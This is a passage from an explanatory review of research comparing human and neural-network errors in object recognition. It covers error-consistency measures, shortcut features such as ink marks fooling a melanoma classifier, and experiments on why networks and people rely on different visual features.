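| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made nearly the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50 and shared few with people. The highest κ for any two networks was 0.793, between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer network of a different design. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on the cue-conflict images or line drawings.

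*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) then tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred, rotated and noisy photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The table gives averages over all 17 sets for five of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Error consistency with people (κ) |
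|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (a ResNet trained on 14 million images) | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Of the 52 networks, CLIP had the highest error consistency with people. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was the most accurate, but its errors were barely more similar to people's than AlexNet's were. Neither high accuracy nor a large training set is enough to make a network err like a person.

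On five of the 17 sets of images, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the networks, and the networks closest to people in accuracy also made the errors most like people's. On sketches, CLIP and a few other networks with very large training sets were nearly as consistent with people as people were with one another. On the other 12 sets, the best networks were more accurate than people, and more accurate networks did not make errors more like people's.

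Pairs of networks again tended to make mistakes on the same images, especially if they had been trained on the same data. On five sets of images, κ between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a stylised version of it, κ was lower on every set, ranging from 0.09 to 0.67.

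### Newer models

Models trained on web images have probably already seen many blurred and noisy photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six stranger distortions and tested 19 people and 58 vision models on the distorted images, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, was the most accurate model they tested.

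| Distortion | Average person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 53.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% |
| Patches of other photographs on top | 29.1% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 53.4% |
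| All six | 47.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 67.5% |

Gemini's overall accuracy was only three percentage points higher than the average person's, but Gemini and people made very different mistakes. Gemini was about 25 points less accurate on the shifted strips and 31 points more accurate on the checkerboard.

Li and colleagues report an error consistency between people and the vision models of 0 to 0.4 in one part of their paper and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. Because both ranges are close to those for older networks, Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. However, only one person saw each image, so the experiment can't show how consistent two people's errors would have been.

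*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, at different levels of distortion, people were more consistent with each other than with almost any of the models. One person's mistake on an image predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's.

Two other papers look for ways to reduce the difference. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from images makes models behave more like people, which fits the evidence that networks depend on fine detail more than people do. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares models that learn only to tell categories apart with models that also learn to generate images, and finds that models somewhere between the two match people best.

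*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) adjusts the measure for how difficult people find each item. If seven of ten people classify a picture correctly, a model that is also correct gets an agreement of 0.7 for that picture, and a model that is wrong gets 0.3. The paper treats the average κ between two people as the highest score a model can reach. But *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* points out that a model can exceed this average. A model that erred only on the pictures most people miss could do so, because each person also makes some mistakes that others do not.

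### Other influences on error consistency

Unequal accuracy limits κ however similar two learners are in other respects. If one is right more often, they must disagree on at least the difference between their accuracies, so the highest possible value is

κ_max = (1 − |p₁ − p₂| − E) / (1 − E),

where E is the expected agreement. On the checkerboard images, EVA-G was right 97.2% of the time and people 53.1%. Two learners with these accuracies can't have a κ above about 0.06. If one learner makes no mistakes at all, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

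The limit probably partly explains the low values from 2020. Kim and colleagues found that networks named 20% of the shapes in the cue-conflict images when they could choose only among preselected classes, while people named 78%. If shape counts as the right answer, κ for learners with these accuracies can't exceed about 0.13, and 0.068 is about half of that. The accuracies come from other participants and networks, so the limit is only approximate. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so κ between them can be much higher.

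It may also have contributed to the split between the sets of images in 2021. Improving a network raised the limit where people were more accurate, because the network came closer to their accuracy, but lowered it where networks were already ahead.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low values for people and networks partly to unequal accuracy. It traces the very high values for pairs of networks to biases in their decisions. If two networks both answer "dog" too often, for example, they will both be right about most dogs and wrong about many other animals, even if they otherwise use different features.

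Small samples make κ uncertain. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in the 2021 results. They reanalysed those results by repeatedly resampling the original answers and recalculating every average. People were still more consistent with one another than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The same was true of Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the other top ten could have been second.

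They recommend at least 1,000 items per learner, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. They also suggest using images that people classify correctly half the time, because κ then equals the proportion of copied answers even if the network's accuracy isn't 50%. This makes κ easier to interpret, but κ still has an upper limit, which is only 0.06 for a network with 97% accuracy.

### Different ways of being wrong

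Error consistency treats answers only as right or wrong, so if a person calls a cat a tiger and a network calls it an elephant, they count as agreeing. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins uses a hairless cat to explain why it matters which wrong answer a system gives. A system that gave more weight to shape might mistake the cat for a tiger, which is at least a similar animal, while many systems that rely on surface texture would mistake it for an elephant.

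Networks sometimes confuse the same categories that people do. Wardle and Baker describe an experiment in which people, monkeys and networks identified computer-generated objects from 24 categories on unrelated backgrounds. All three tended to confuse the same categories with one another, but people and networks made these mistakes on different images. A network may therefore match people in which categories it treats as similar, yet still misclassify pictures that people find easy. Networks tend to give stranger answers, such as "chainmail" for a cat made of crosses, when the pictures are unlike those in the training set.

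A system that describes a whole scene can also leave something out. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) distinguishes between failing to detect an object, misclassifying it, and recognising it but not mentioning it. For recent models, the researchers found out which had happened by asking the model about the missing object, for instance whether a person standing next to a wall was holding anything. Two systems that leave out the same object could answer this question differently.

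κ also doesn't reflect how confident a learner was. Experimenters in 2021 told people to guess if they were unsure, and Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini the same instruction, but κ counts a wrong guess and a confident mistake equally. Confidence can vary widely, and a network can be more confident when it is wrong. In the well-known adversarial example, a network gave "panda" a probability of about 58% before an invisible change to the image and "gibbon" more than 99% afterwards.

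People can be sensitive to small changes too. In a 2016 study, Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small step reduced the proportion of people who recognised it by 0.71, but the accuracy of computer programs by only 0.14. Funke and colleagues object that the researchers had chosen the pictures by finding where people failed. When researchers chose them by finding where a network failed, the network lost a moderately large part of its accuracy and people lost little. The original contrast is therefore due more to how the researchers chose the pictures than to which learner is more sensitive to small changes.

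### Mistakes that people make

In the experiments with coloured patches, a characteristic human mistake was to miss a clearly visible feature that identified the category. People may have failed in a similar way on the checkerboard images. They got nearly half wrong, even though they had two and a half seconds to look and the images contained enough information for EVA-G to classify almost all of them correctly.

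When shapes or patches covered most of the object, some of people's mistakes may have been reasonable. At the strongest level, the added patches hid about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that models still classified the object correctly by using the background as a proxy.

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with features. They get tired, and their answers can depend on the pictures they saw just before. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the pictures differently for each participant, because otherwise everyone might err on the last pictures from tiredness. Shuffling prevents this false agreement, but lapses still lower the κ between two people, so the value of 0.331 probably understates how similarly people use features. An ordinary image network has no such lapses and gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture.

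### Ink on the skin

Robbins warns that a model that reads medical images may learn to associate an image artefact with a disease. In a 2019 paper in *JAMA Dermatology*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues measured the effect of one such artefact, violet ink. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with it, so it is likely to be more common in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, than in those of harmless moles.

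The researchers tested a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 skin images and approved for medical use in Europe. They gave it images of 107 harmless moles without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

| Image | Harmless moles classified as melanoma |
|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
| With ink | 58 of 107 (54.2%) |
| Ink cropped out | 3 of 107 (2.8%) |

The network's decisions changed with the ink, even though the moles, and therefore the defining feature, were the same in every row. Cropping also removed some of the surrounding skin, which may be why the network did better on the cropped images than on images that had never had ink. The network found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with ink.

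The ink also raised the probability that the network gave to melanoma, so trusting only its more confident answers would have done little to protect a doctor from these errors. The experiment shows that the ink influenced the network, but not how the network had learned to use it. A doctor also sees the ink, but knows that it isn't part of the mole.

### When different mistakes help

Error consistency determines how many mistakes a second opinion could catch. If two learners are each wrong on a share e of the items, both are wrong on

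e² + κe(1 − e).

The table applies this formula to pairs with 90% accuracy, using values of κ from the cue-conflict images. Other tasks would have other values, so the table only illustrates how much κ matters.

| Pair | κ | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two learners with independent errors | 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
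| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 7.4% | 5.2% |

If a further test, such as a biopsy, settled every disagreement correctly, the person and the network would be left with errors on at most 1.6% of the items, compared with up to 4.0% for two people. The person and the network would need more tests, however, because they disagree more often. If each pair settled its disagreements by tossing a coin instead, the error rate would be 10% in every row. Different mistakes therefore help a team only if it has some way to find out which member is right.

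Two convolutional networks are a poor check on each other because they tend to get the same items wrong. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining several networks works best when their errors are independent. The problem also applies to language models that check one another's work, and Klein and colleagues mention a variant of error consistency that other researchers developed to compare such models.

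A network's mistakes are also harder for people to foresee when they differ from people's own. By the formula, if a person and a ResNet-50 each classified 1,000 items with 90% accuracy, the person would be right on about 84 of the 100 items that the network got wrong. The person could correct those 84 errors by checking every item, but would miss most of them by checking only the items that looked difficult, because people find most of those 84 items easy. If the network made exactly the same mistakes as the person, the person would know where to expect them but could not correct them without help.

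Testing a network beforehand helps only if the test includes the conditions that cause its mistakes. A clinic that tested the melanoma network on the 107 harmless moles without ink would have expected about 17 false alarms, but would have had 58 when the same moles were marked with ink.

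## Why people and networks settle on different features

A clinic will test a network on moles marked with violet ink only if someone suspects that the ink affects its answers. To predict such failures, we need to know why a network relies on the ink when a doctor does not. Researchers have looked for the reason in the algorithm that adjusts a network's connections, in people's limits and habits, in what each learner has seen before, and in what the training rewards. People and networks differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. Better evidence comes from experiments that change one of these factors and measure whether the learner then uses a different feature.

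### How gradient descent favours the stronger feature

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each connection in proportion to the error and to the strength of the signal it carried. A feature with larger values therefore produces larger changes.

The red circles in category A and blue squares in category B make a simple example. Suppose a network receives only two numbers for each item. Colour is +2 for red and −2 for blue, because it covers much of the image, while shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The correct answer y is +1 for A and −1 for B. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

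ŷ = w_colour × colour + w_shape × shape.

Both weights start at 0. After each pass through the training set, a weight changes by

0.05 × average of [(y − ŷ) × value of the feature].

The table shows each feature's contribution to the answer (its weight times its size) in two versions of the task. In the first version, both features are always right. In the second version, each feature is wrong on 10% of the items, independently of the other feature.

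| Passes | Always right: colour, shape | Right on 90%: colour, shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.75, 0.19 | 0.63, 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| No further change | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.49, 0.49 |

After one pass, colour contributes four times as much as shape because its input is twice as large, which doubles both the change in its weight and the effect of that weight on the output. If both features are always right, the error soon disappears and shape's contribution stays smaller. For a blue circle, the trained network adds −0.80 and +0.20, so it answers by colour. If the features are sometimes wrong, some error remains, and further training gradually makes their contributions equal. In this network, the stronger feature keeps its early advantage only if training stops early or no training item contradicts that feature.

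A second layer makes the network learn in stages. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, use a formula from earlier work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues for how strongly a two-layer linear network has learned a distinction after time t:

a(t) = (s/d) / [1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) × e^(−2st/τ)].

Here s measures how strongly the distinction connects the inputs with the answers, d is its variance in the inputs, a₀ is its strength at the start, and τ sets the pace of training. Suppose two separate distinctions have s values of 2 and 1, and both have a d of 1 and an a₀ of 0.001. When the network has half learned the stronger distinction, the weaker one has reached 4% of its final strength. A single-layer network would half learn both at the same time.

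### When an easier feature beats a better one

Practical networks are nonlinear, and many of their units are ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Hermann and colleagues tested whether this nonlinearity makes the advantage of an available feature last. They generated data with a "core" feature that predicted the category correctly 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was less reliable but easier to extract because they had scaled up its values.

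When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. They also relied on a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. One such shortcut was right 85% of the time and had values 64 times as large as those of the core feature. Adding layers increased this bias, while networks without nonlinear units showed little of it. A ResNet-18 had the same bias with images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the category. It could rely on the larger object's colour even when that colour was less predictive.

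Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a linear network has no bias towards availability, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ,

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance from a category's average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and one of 85% to a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the poorer feature wins once its values are more than 1.24 times as large as the better one's. The proof relies on approximations, including very little variation within each category. It gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a real network.

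They then tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, the networks' mistakes on birds in the wrong surroundings increased more than the best classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background reduced these mistakes. Because the learning algorithm stayed the same, this is good evidence that availability itself affects which feature a network uses.

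### Features that most of the training images share

A 2026 result describes the same process in terms of what one training image teaches a network about another. The neural tangent kernel is a table with an entry for each pair of images, which records how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Mathematicians can break this table down into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of answers that the network learns separately. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it, since the share of the error that remains after time t is

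e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the network has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern when it has removed only 37% of the error in the second.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved for linear networks that a shortcut has a large eigenvalue when most of the training images share it. They also calculated how much the shortcut matters once training is over. In the simplest case, where the groups of images point in unrelated directions and vary equally, the size of the weight for a group is

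w = πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the group's share of the images, m is the distance of its average from zero, and σ² is the variance within groups. Suppose that 90% of the images fit the shortcut, 10% do not, and m is 1. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, so the rarer images count almost as much. Hermann and colleagues had assumed a small variance, but Lim and colleagues point out that real images vary a great deal.

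The two papers are compatible, although one finds no bias in linear networks and the other finds shortcuts in them. Hermann and colleagues compared networks with the best classifier for the training data, whereas the weights in the formula are themselves the best fit to that data by squared error, so a perfect algorithm would arrive at them too. The first result of Lim and colleagues therefore concerns the speed of gradient descent, while their second concerns which solution the data and the scoring favour. A known remedy that penalises large outputs did not remove the shortcut from the solution, which fits this reading.

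Lim and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels that followed the shortcut matched the high-eigenvalue patterns better than the true labels did. But they had chosen those shortcut labels by looking at the network's answers, so it is not surprising that the labels matched what the network learned easily.

### Why colour is easier than shape for a network

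A theory of availability must also explain why colour and texture are so available. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, studied this with very simple pictures. In one set, every horizontal rectangle was red or blue and every vertical one was green or magenta, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the category. Other sets used L and T shapes, or stripes instead of colours.

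They trained four standard networks on these pictures from scratch, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On conflict items, all four answered by colour or texture nearly every time, and when tested on shape alone they scored at or very near chance. The convolutional networks could often learn shape when it was the only useful feature in training. On plain grey rectangles, VGG-19 reached 98% and ResNet-50 reached 76%. But ResNet-50 failed to learn the grey L and T shapes, so a preference for colour was not its only problem.

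Jarvers and Neumann examined the training steps of a small convolutional network to see how the preference arises. Every red rectangle changes a filter that responds weakly to red in the same way, so the changes add up when the algorithm averages over a batch of images. Changes to a filter that responds to vertical edges partly cancel out, because every rectangle has two such edges and the effect of each image depends on the rectangle's colour and the background's brightness. The measurements agreed with this account. Images of the same category produced similar changes in a network that used colour, and to a lesser extent in one that used texture, but not in one that used shape.

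If this account is right, a network should learn more about shape when fewer images change the same connections. Jarvers and Neumann tested this with a network in which neighbouring positions compete, so fewer units are active for each image. After training on the coloured rectangles, it classified 86.5% of grey rectangles correctly and 68.6% of the conflict items by shape. The effect was smaller with coloured L and T shapes, where the network got 63.9% right by shape alone. With striped rectangles, it showed no reliable preference for either feature.

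This intervention changed which feature the network used without changing the pictures or the labels, but it did not completely isolate the cause. Competition between neighbours also weakens the response to uniform areas and strengthens the response to edges, so it may have favoured shape just by making colour a weaker signal.

These experiments explain which feature a network chooses once we know which features are strong in its input. They don't explain why people choose differently, since the brain may also learn from its errors. Using the learning rule to explain that difference also requires evidence that the same features are not equally easy for people and networks.

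### Limited attention and blocking

People can attend to only a few features at once, so they may miss a feature no matter how well it predicts the category. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2019), in *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, varied how many features the items had. Extra irrelevant features made people learn less well when a single feature determined the category, but extra features did no harm when the members of a category shared many features that were each partly predictive. A model with limited capacity fitted people's learning best in almost all conditions, out of the three models compared.

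A short calculation shows why limited capacity would have this effect. Suppose a learner can follow any three features. If only one of four features matters, the learner has a 75% chance of following it, but if only one of sixteen matters, the chance is 19%. If instead every feature is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of any three is right about 90% of the time, no matter how many other features the item has. A network that adjusts all its weights at once does not have to choose which features to follow, which may be why the networks of Malhotra and colleagues could learn the coloured patch that people missed.

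People may also ignore a feature because another one already does the job. Psychologists call this blocking. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, and then presented a light together with the noise. The rats learned little about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained such results in 1972 with the rule

change in a cue's strength = rate × (actual outcome − outcome predicted by all cues together).

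This is essentially the rule the colour-and-shape network follows. If we train that network on shape alone until its answers are perfect and then add colour, the error is already zero, so the weight for colour stays at zero. Blocking therefore doesn't distinguish people from networks. It also can't explain by itself why people look for shape in a new category. At the start, nobody knows which shape goes with the word "modi", so the error is large and any feature can still be learned. Something else must carry over from earlier categories, and a habit of attending to shape is the obvious candidate.

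In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short period of learning can create such a habit. Their 1,027 participants sorted drawings of bugs into good and bad. One group first learned a rule about a single feature, such as the wings, and the other learned a rule that combined two features. Everyone then sorted bugs of another colour. A single feature gave the right answer for six of the eight kinds of these bugs, and the other two kinds were exceptions.

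During the one-feature training, people slowed down more when the relevant feature changed from one bug to the next than when an irrelevant one did. This difference grew with practice, so their attention had evidently narrowed. In the new task, they had more trouble with the exceptions, relative to the other bugs, than people who had learned the two-feature rule. In the final test, however, the earlier training made no overall difference to accuracy.

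Small networks trained in the same two stages also carried a preference for simple rules into the new task. The effect of the earlier training disappeared when the experimenters froze the networks' hidden layer and trained only the output. A preference can therefore carry over if training has changed a network's internal features, although the shape-biased ResNet-50's preference for shape did not carry over to new categories. Preferences could carry over much more easily with the bugs because they had only three features and both stages used the same ones.

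Both explanations are needed for the results with coloured patches. A limit explains why people could not learn to use the single patch at all, and a habit explains why they ignored patch size only when shape was available. The experiment with bugs shows that about half an hour of practice can redirect attention. It doesn't show that adults attend to shape because they grew up among solid objects, since experimenters can't vary the objects people grow up with.

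### Views from several sides

People see objects from many angles and in motion, and their two eyes give them a sense of depth. A network trained on ImageNet learns from separate photographs of unrelated things. If the human preference for shape comes from experience, networks with more human-like experience should become better at using shape.

Bonnen and colleagues tested this with VGGT, a transformer that learns from sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene. For each picture, it predicts where the camera was and how far away each point is. It also gives a confidence c for each distance. Leaving out a similar term for differences between neighbouring points, the error that training reduces is

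c × |predicted distance − true distance| − α log c,

where α is a constant. High confidence is costly when the prediction is wrong, and the last term makes low confidence costly too. The training involves no object names or categories.

Each test item had three images, two showing the same object from different views and one showing a different object. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in which they picked the odd one out among everyday objects or abstract shapes. VGGT was never trained on this task. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the images in pairs and took as its answer the image whose pairs got the lowest confidence from the model, since two different objects should be hard to fit into one scene. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect performance scores 100%.

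| Learner | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 78.9% |
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% |

The difference between people and VGGT was not statistically significant. VGGT tended to be confident on items that people found easy. People were right 63.0% of the time on the items where VGGT's confidence separated the objects least, and 92.5% of the time where it separated them most. Across 30 groups of items, VGGT's confidence and people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation, so this correlation looks stronger than it would for single items.

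The comparison with DINOv2-Large is especially informative because VGGT uses it as its first stage. Images pass through DINOv2 before they reach the layers that learned from several views, so DINOv2's output must contain much of the necessary information about shape, which the additional training made usable.

It isn't clear which part of the training did this. VGGT has more layers than DINOv2 alone, processes two images together, learned from measured distances and camera positions, and was trained on different pictures. Bonnen and colleagues also obtained the two models' answers in different ways. For DINOv2, they compared its internal representations of the separate images and chose the least similar one. A fairer control would be a network with VGGT's design that was trained on unrelated photographs and answered in the same way. The task also didn't set one feature against another, as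 a cue-conflict test does, so a network could do very well on it and still classify new objects by colour.

Other results show that experience matters, but training on more natural photographs may not be enough to make networks match people. In Jarvers and Neumann's experiments, vision transformers trained from scratch could not learn the grey shapes, while those first trained on ImageNet could. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to reflect what people encounter, matched human judgements of similarity very poorly.

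### Labels that reward any predictor

Most image networks learn from labels, which don't indicate why an answer is right. A network that answers "cow" because of the grass reduces its training error as much as one that recognises the animal. In the table for colour and shape, learning stopped as soon as the two together gave the right answers, although shape contributed only a fifth of the total. On this view, networks use different features from people because their training doesn't require them to use the same ones.

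One way to test this is to change what training rewards. Aglinskas and Anzellotti did this by adding a separate error term for the body in their action videos. Google DeepMind made a more ambitious attempt by rewarding networks for judging similarity as people do.

In the odd-one-out task, people see three photographs and choose the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied this task to networks by finding the two images that a network represents as most alike and counting the third as its choice. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, because the models give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

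The THINGS collection contains millions of such human choices but only a few thousand images. Networks that train on it directly soon fit those images too closely and forget other skills. The DeepMind researchers therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small addition to it on the human choices, which gave them a "teacher".
2. The teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices for about a million ImageNet photographs. They called the result AligNet.
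3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's choices, including how uncertain it was.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new human judgements at three levels. Coarse sets contained three very different things, fine sets contained three things from the same category, and boundary sets tested whether a learner could tell where one category ends. The table shows how often the models agreed with people's majority choice, given as a range across models. Guessing would give 33%.

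| Level | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gain was at the coarse level, where one widely used type of network had started barely above guessing. A model can exceed the agreement among people because it only has to predict the majority answer, from which individual people often depart. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. At the coarse level, its correlation with the time people took to decide rose from almost zero before the training to about 0.5 afterwards.

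At the fine level, no student agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and the best student scored no higher than the 62.9% that DINOv1 had achieved without the extra training. Two large multimodal models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before the extra training and clearly worse than the students, so language had not closed the gap with people either.

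The new training also helped with ordinary classification. It improved results in 32 of 40 comparisons in which models learned categories from one labelled image per category. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Before the training, a standard vision transformer represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented them as more similar to pictures of other animals. This suggests that the retrained model relied less on such features, at least when comparing very different things.

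The results support the view that ordinary labels do not determine which features a network learns. But besides a new training objective, the students received information that the labels lacked. The human choices showed, for instance, that a lizard has more in common with a dog than with a leaf. It is therefore hard to say how much the objective and the extra information each contributed to the improvement. A student can also reproduce people's choices for different reasons, since animals resemble one another in many ways besides shape. Testing the students on the coloured figures of Malhotra and colleagues would show whether they had become more likely to learn shape for a new category.

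### Simple answers first, for both learners

All four explanations concern a difference between people and networks, but the two also have much in common when they start to learn.

At the very beginning, both may use no feature at all. A learner who knows only that 70% of the items belong to category A can reduce its average error by leaning towards A every time. Researchers call the best answer of this kind the optimal constant solution. For squared error, it is the average of the correct answers:

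ŷ = (1/N) × Σ y.

Rubruck and colleagues looked for this stage in people who spent three days learning which plants grow on which planets. Some plants grew on many planets and others on few. Early in training, people too often chose the common plants for planets where those plants didn't grow, as expected if people learned how common each plant was before learning where it grew. Linear and convolutional networks made the same kind of mistake.

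The researchers proved that a linear network must go through this stage if its units have bias terms, which are adjustable values that don't depend on the input. Linear networks without bias terms skipped it in this task. Convolutional networks without bias terms still went through it when the input images resembled one another, but not when the researchers removed the similarities between classes. Either cause could produce this stage in people, and the researchers could not determine which from the experiment.

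Next come simple rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, had 87 people classify bees that differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule about one feature did better than chance but could not classify every bee. To measure how complex a learner's current rule was, they counted how many single-feature changes would reverse the answer for a bee:

s(f, x) = Σ_j [f(x) ≠ f(x with feature j changed)].

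A rule that depends only on the wings has a score of 1 for every bee. If bees with both stripes and six legs are exceptions to that rule, the average score is 2. The scores of people and of a small network rose during training, and both the people and the network learned the bees that fitted a simple rule before the others.

People still partly followed their first, simple rule after they had learned a better one. When the experimenters hid one feature of each bee, people tended to rely on the feature they had used most during learning. This analysis included only 20 people, all of whom had gone beyond the simple rule by the end of training.

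The 2026 study of bugs made the most detailed comparison. In its first experiment, 207 people learned a rule with exceptions over 240 trials. For each person, Rubruck and colleagues trained a network on the same sequence of bugs. The number of exceptions rose during training for some participants, fell for others, and stayed the same for the rest. The table shows which strategy best described the answers in the final test.

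| Exceptions during training | People: rule with exceptions | Networks: rule with exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from none | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Falling to none | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the share of exceptions stayed constant, both people and networks at first did worse than chance on them because they applied the simple rule to every bug. Both learned the exceptions best when these came late and gradually. In the networks, the hidden units at first represented little except the feature in the rule. A feature that barely affects the hidden units produces only weak corrections, so it is hard to recover. Adding exceptions gradually helped separate them from the bugs that followed the rule. People may learn in a similar way, but the evidence is indirect and comes from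 their reaction times.

Some of the resemblance comes from how the researchers set up the networks. They chose the learning rate, the amount of internal noise and the rate of random answers so that average accuracy would match people's. The advantage of late exceptions did not depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. However, the networks lost a little accuracy on the bugs that followed the rule when exceptions came late, while people improved on them. The loss disappeared after one more block of mixed training, so it came from what the networks had seen last.

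The format of the bugs may matter most for the comparison with photographs. The networks received three numbers, each −1 or +1, instead of pictures, so every feature was equally available and none had to be extracted from an image. Under these conditions, people and networks went through similar stages. In photographs, a texture or a coloured patch may be simple for a network to use but hard for a person to notice. People and networks would then settle on different features because both tend to start with the simplest useful one.

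### Which explanations the interventions support

Learning dynamics are the best-supported explanation for networks' choice of features. Hermann and colleagues changed how available a feature was, Jarvers and Neumann changed how training steps combined, and in both cases the networks came to use other features. But people also prefer features that are easy to learn, so the learning rule can explain the difference between people and networks only if they also differ in which features are easy for each to learn.

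Removing shape from the coloured figures gave direct evidence of a limit in people. Short training can also narrow their attention and affect the next task. A lifetime of such training could plausibly produce the preference for shape, but this is untested. Children could provide better evidence than adults because teaching can still change a larger share of their experience with categories.

The objective clearly matters, because training does not push a network to learn a second feature once the first has removed its errors. It is harder to say how much it matters, because DeepMind's training added human knowledge along with a new objective. The work on multiple views, which produced the largest improvement in the use of shape, also changed the pictures and the network along with the objective.

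Researchers could separate these causes by training four copies of one network on the same pictures. Two copies would see several views of each scene together, and the other two would see the views in random order. In each pair, one copy would predict distances and the other would learn only object names. All four would then learn the categories of coloured figures, with both shape and a second feature available. If only the copies that predicted distances chose shape, the cause would be the objective. If only the copies that saw the views together chose shape, the cause would be the kind of experience. If all four still followed the more available feature, better perception of shape would not be enough to make networks use it for new categories.
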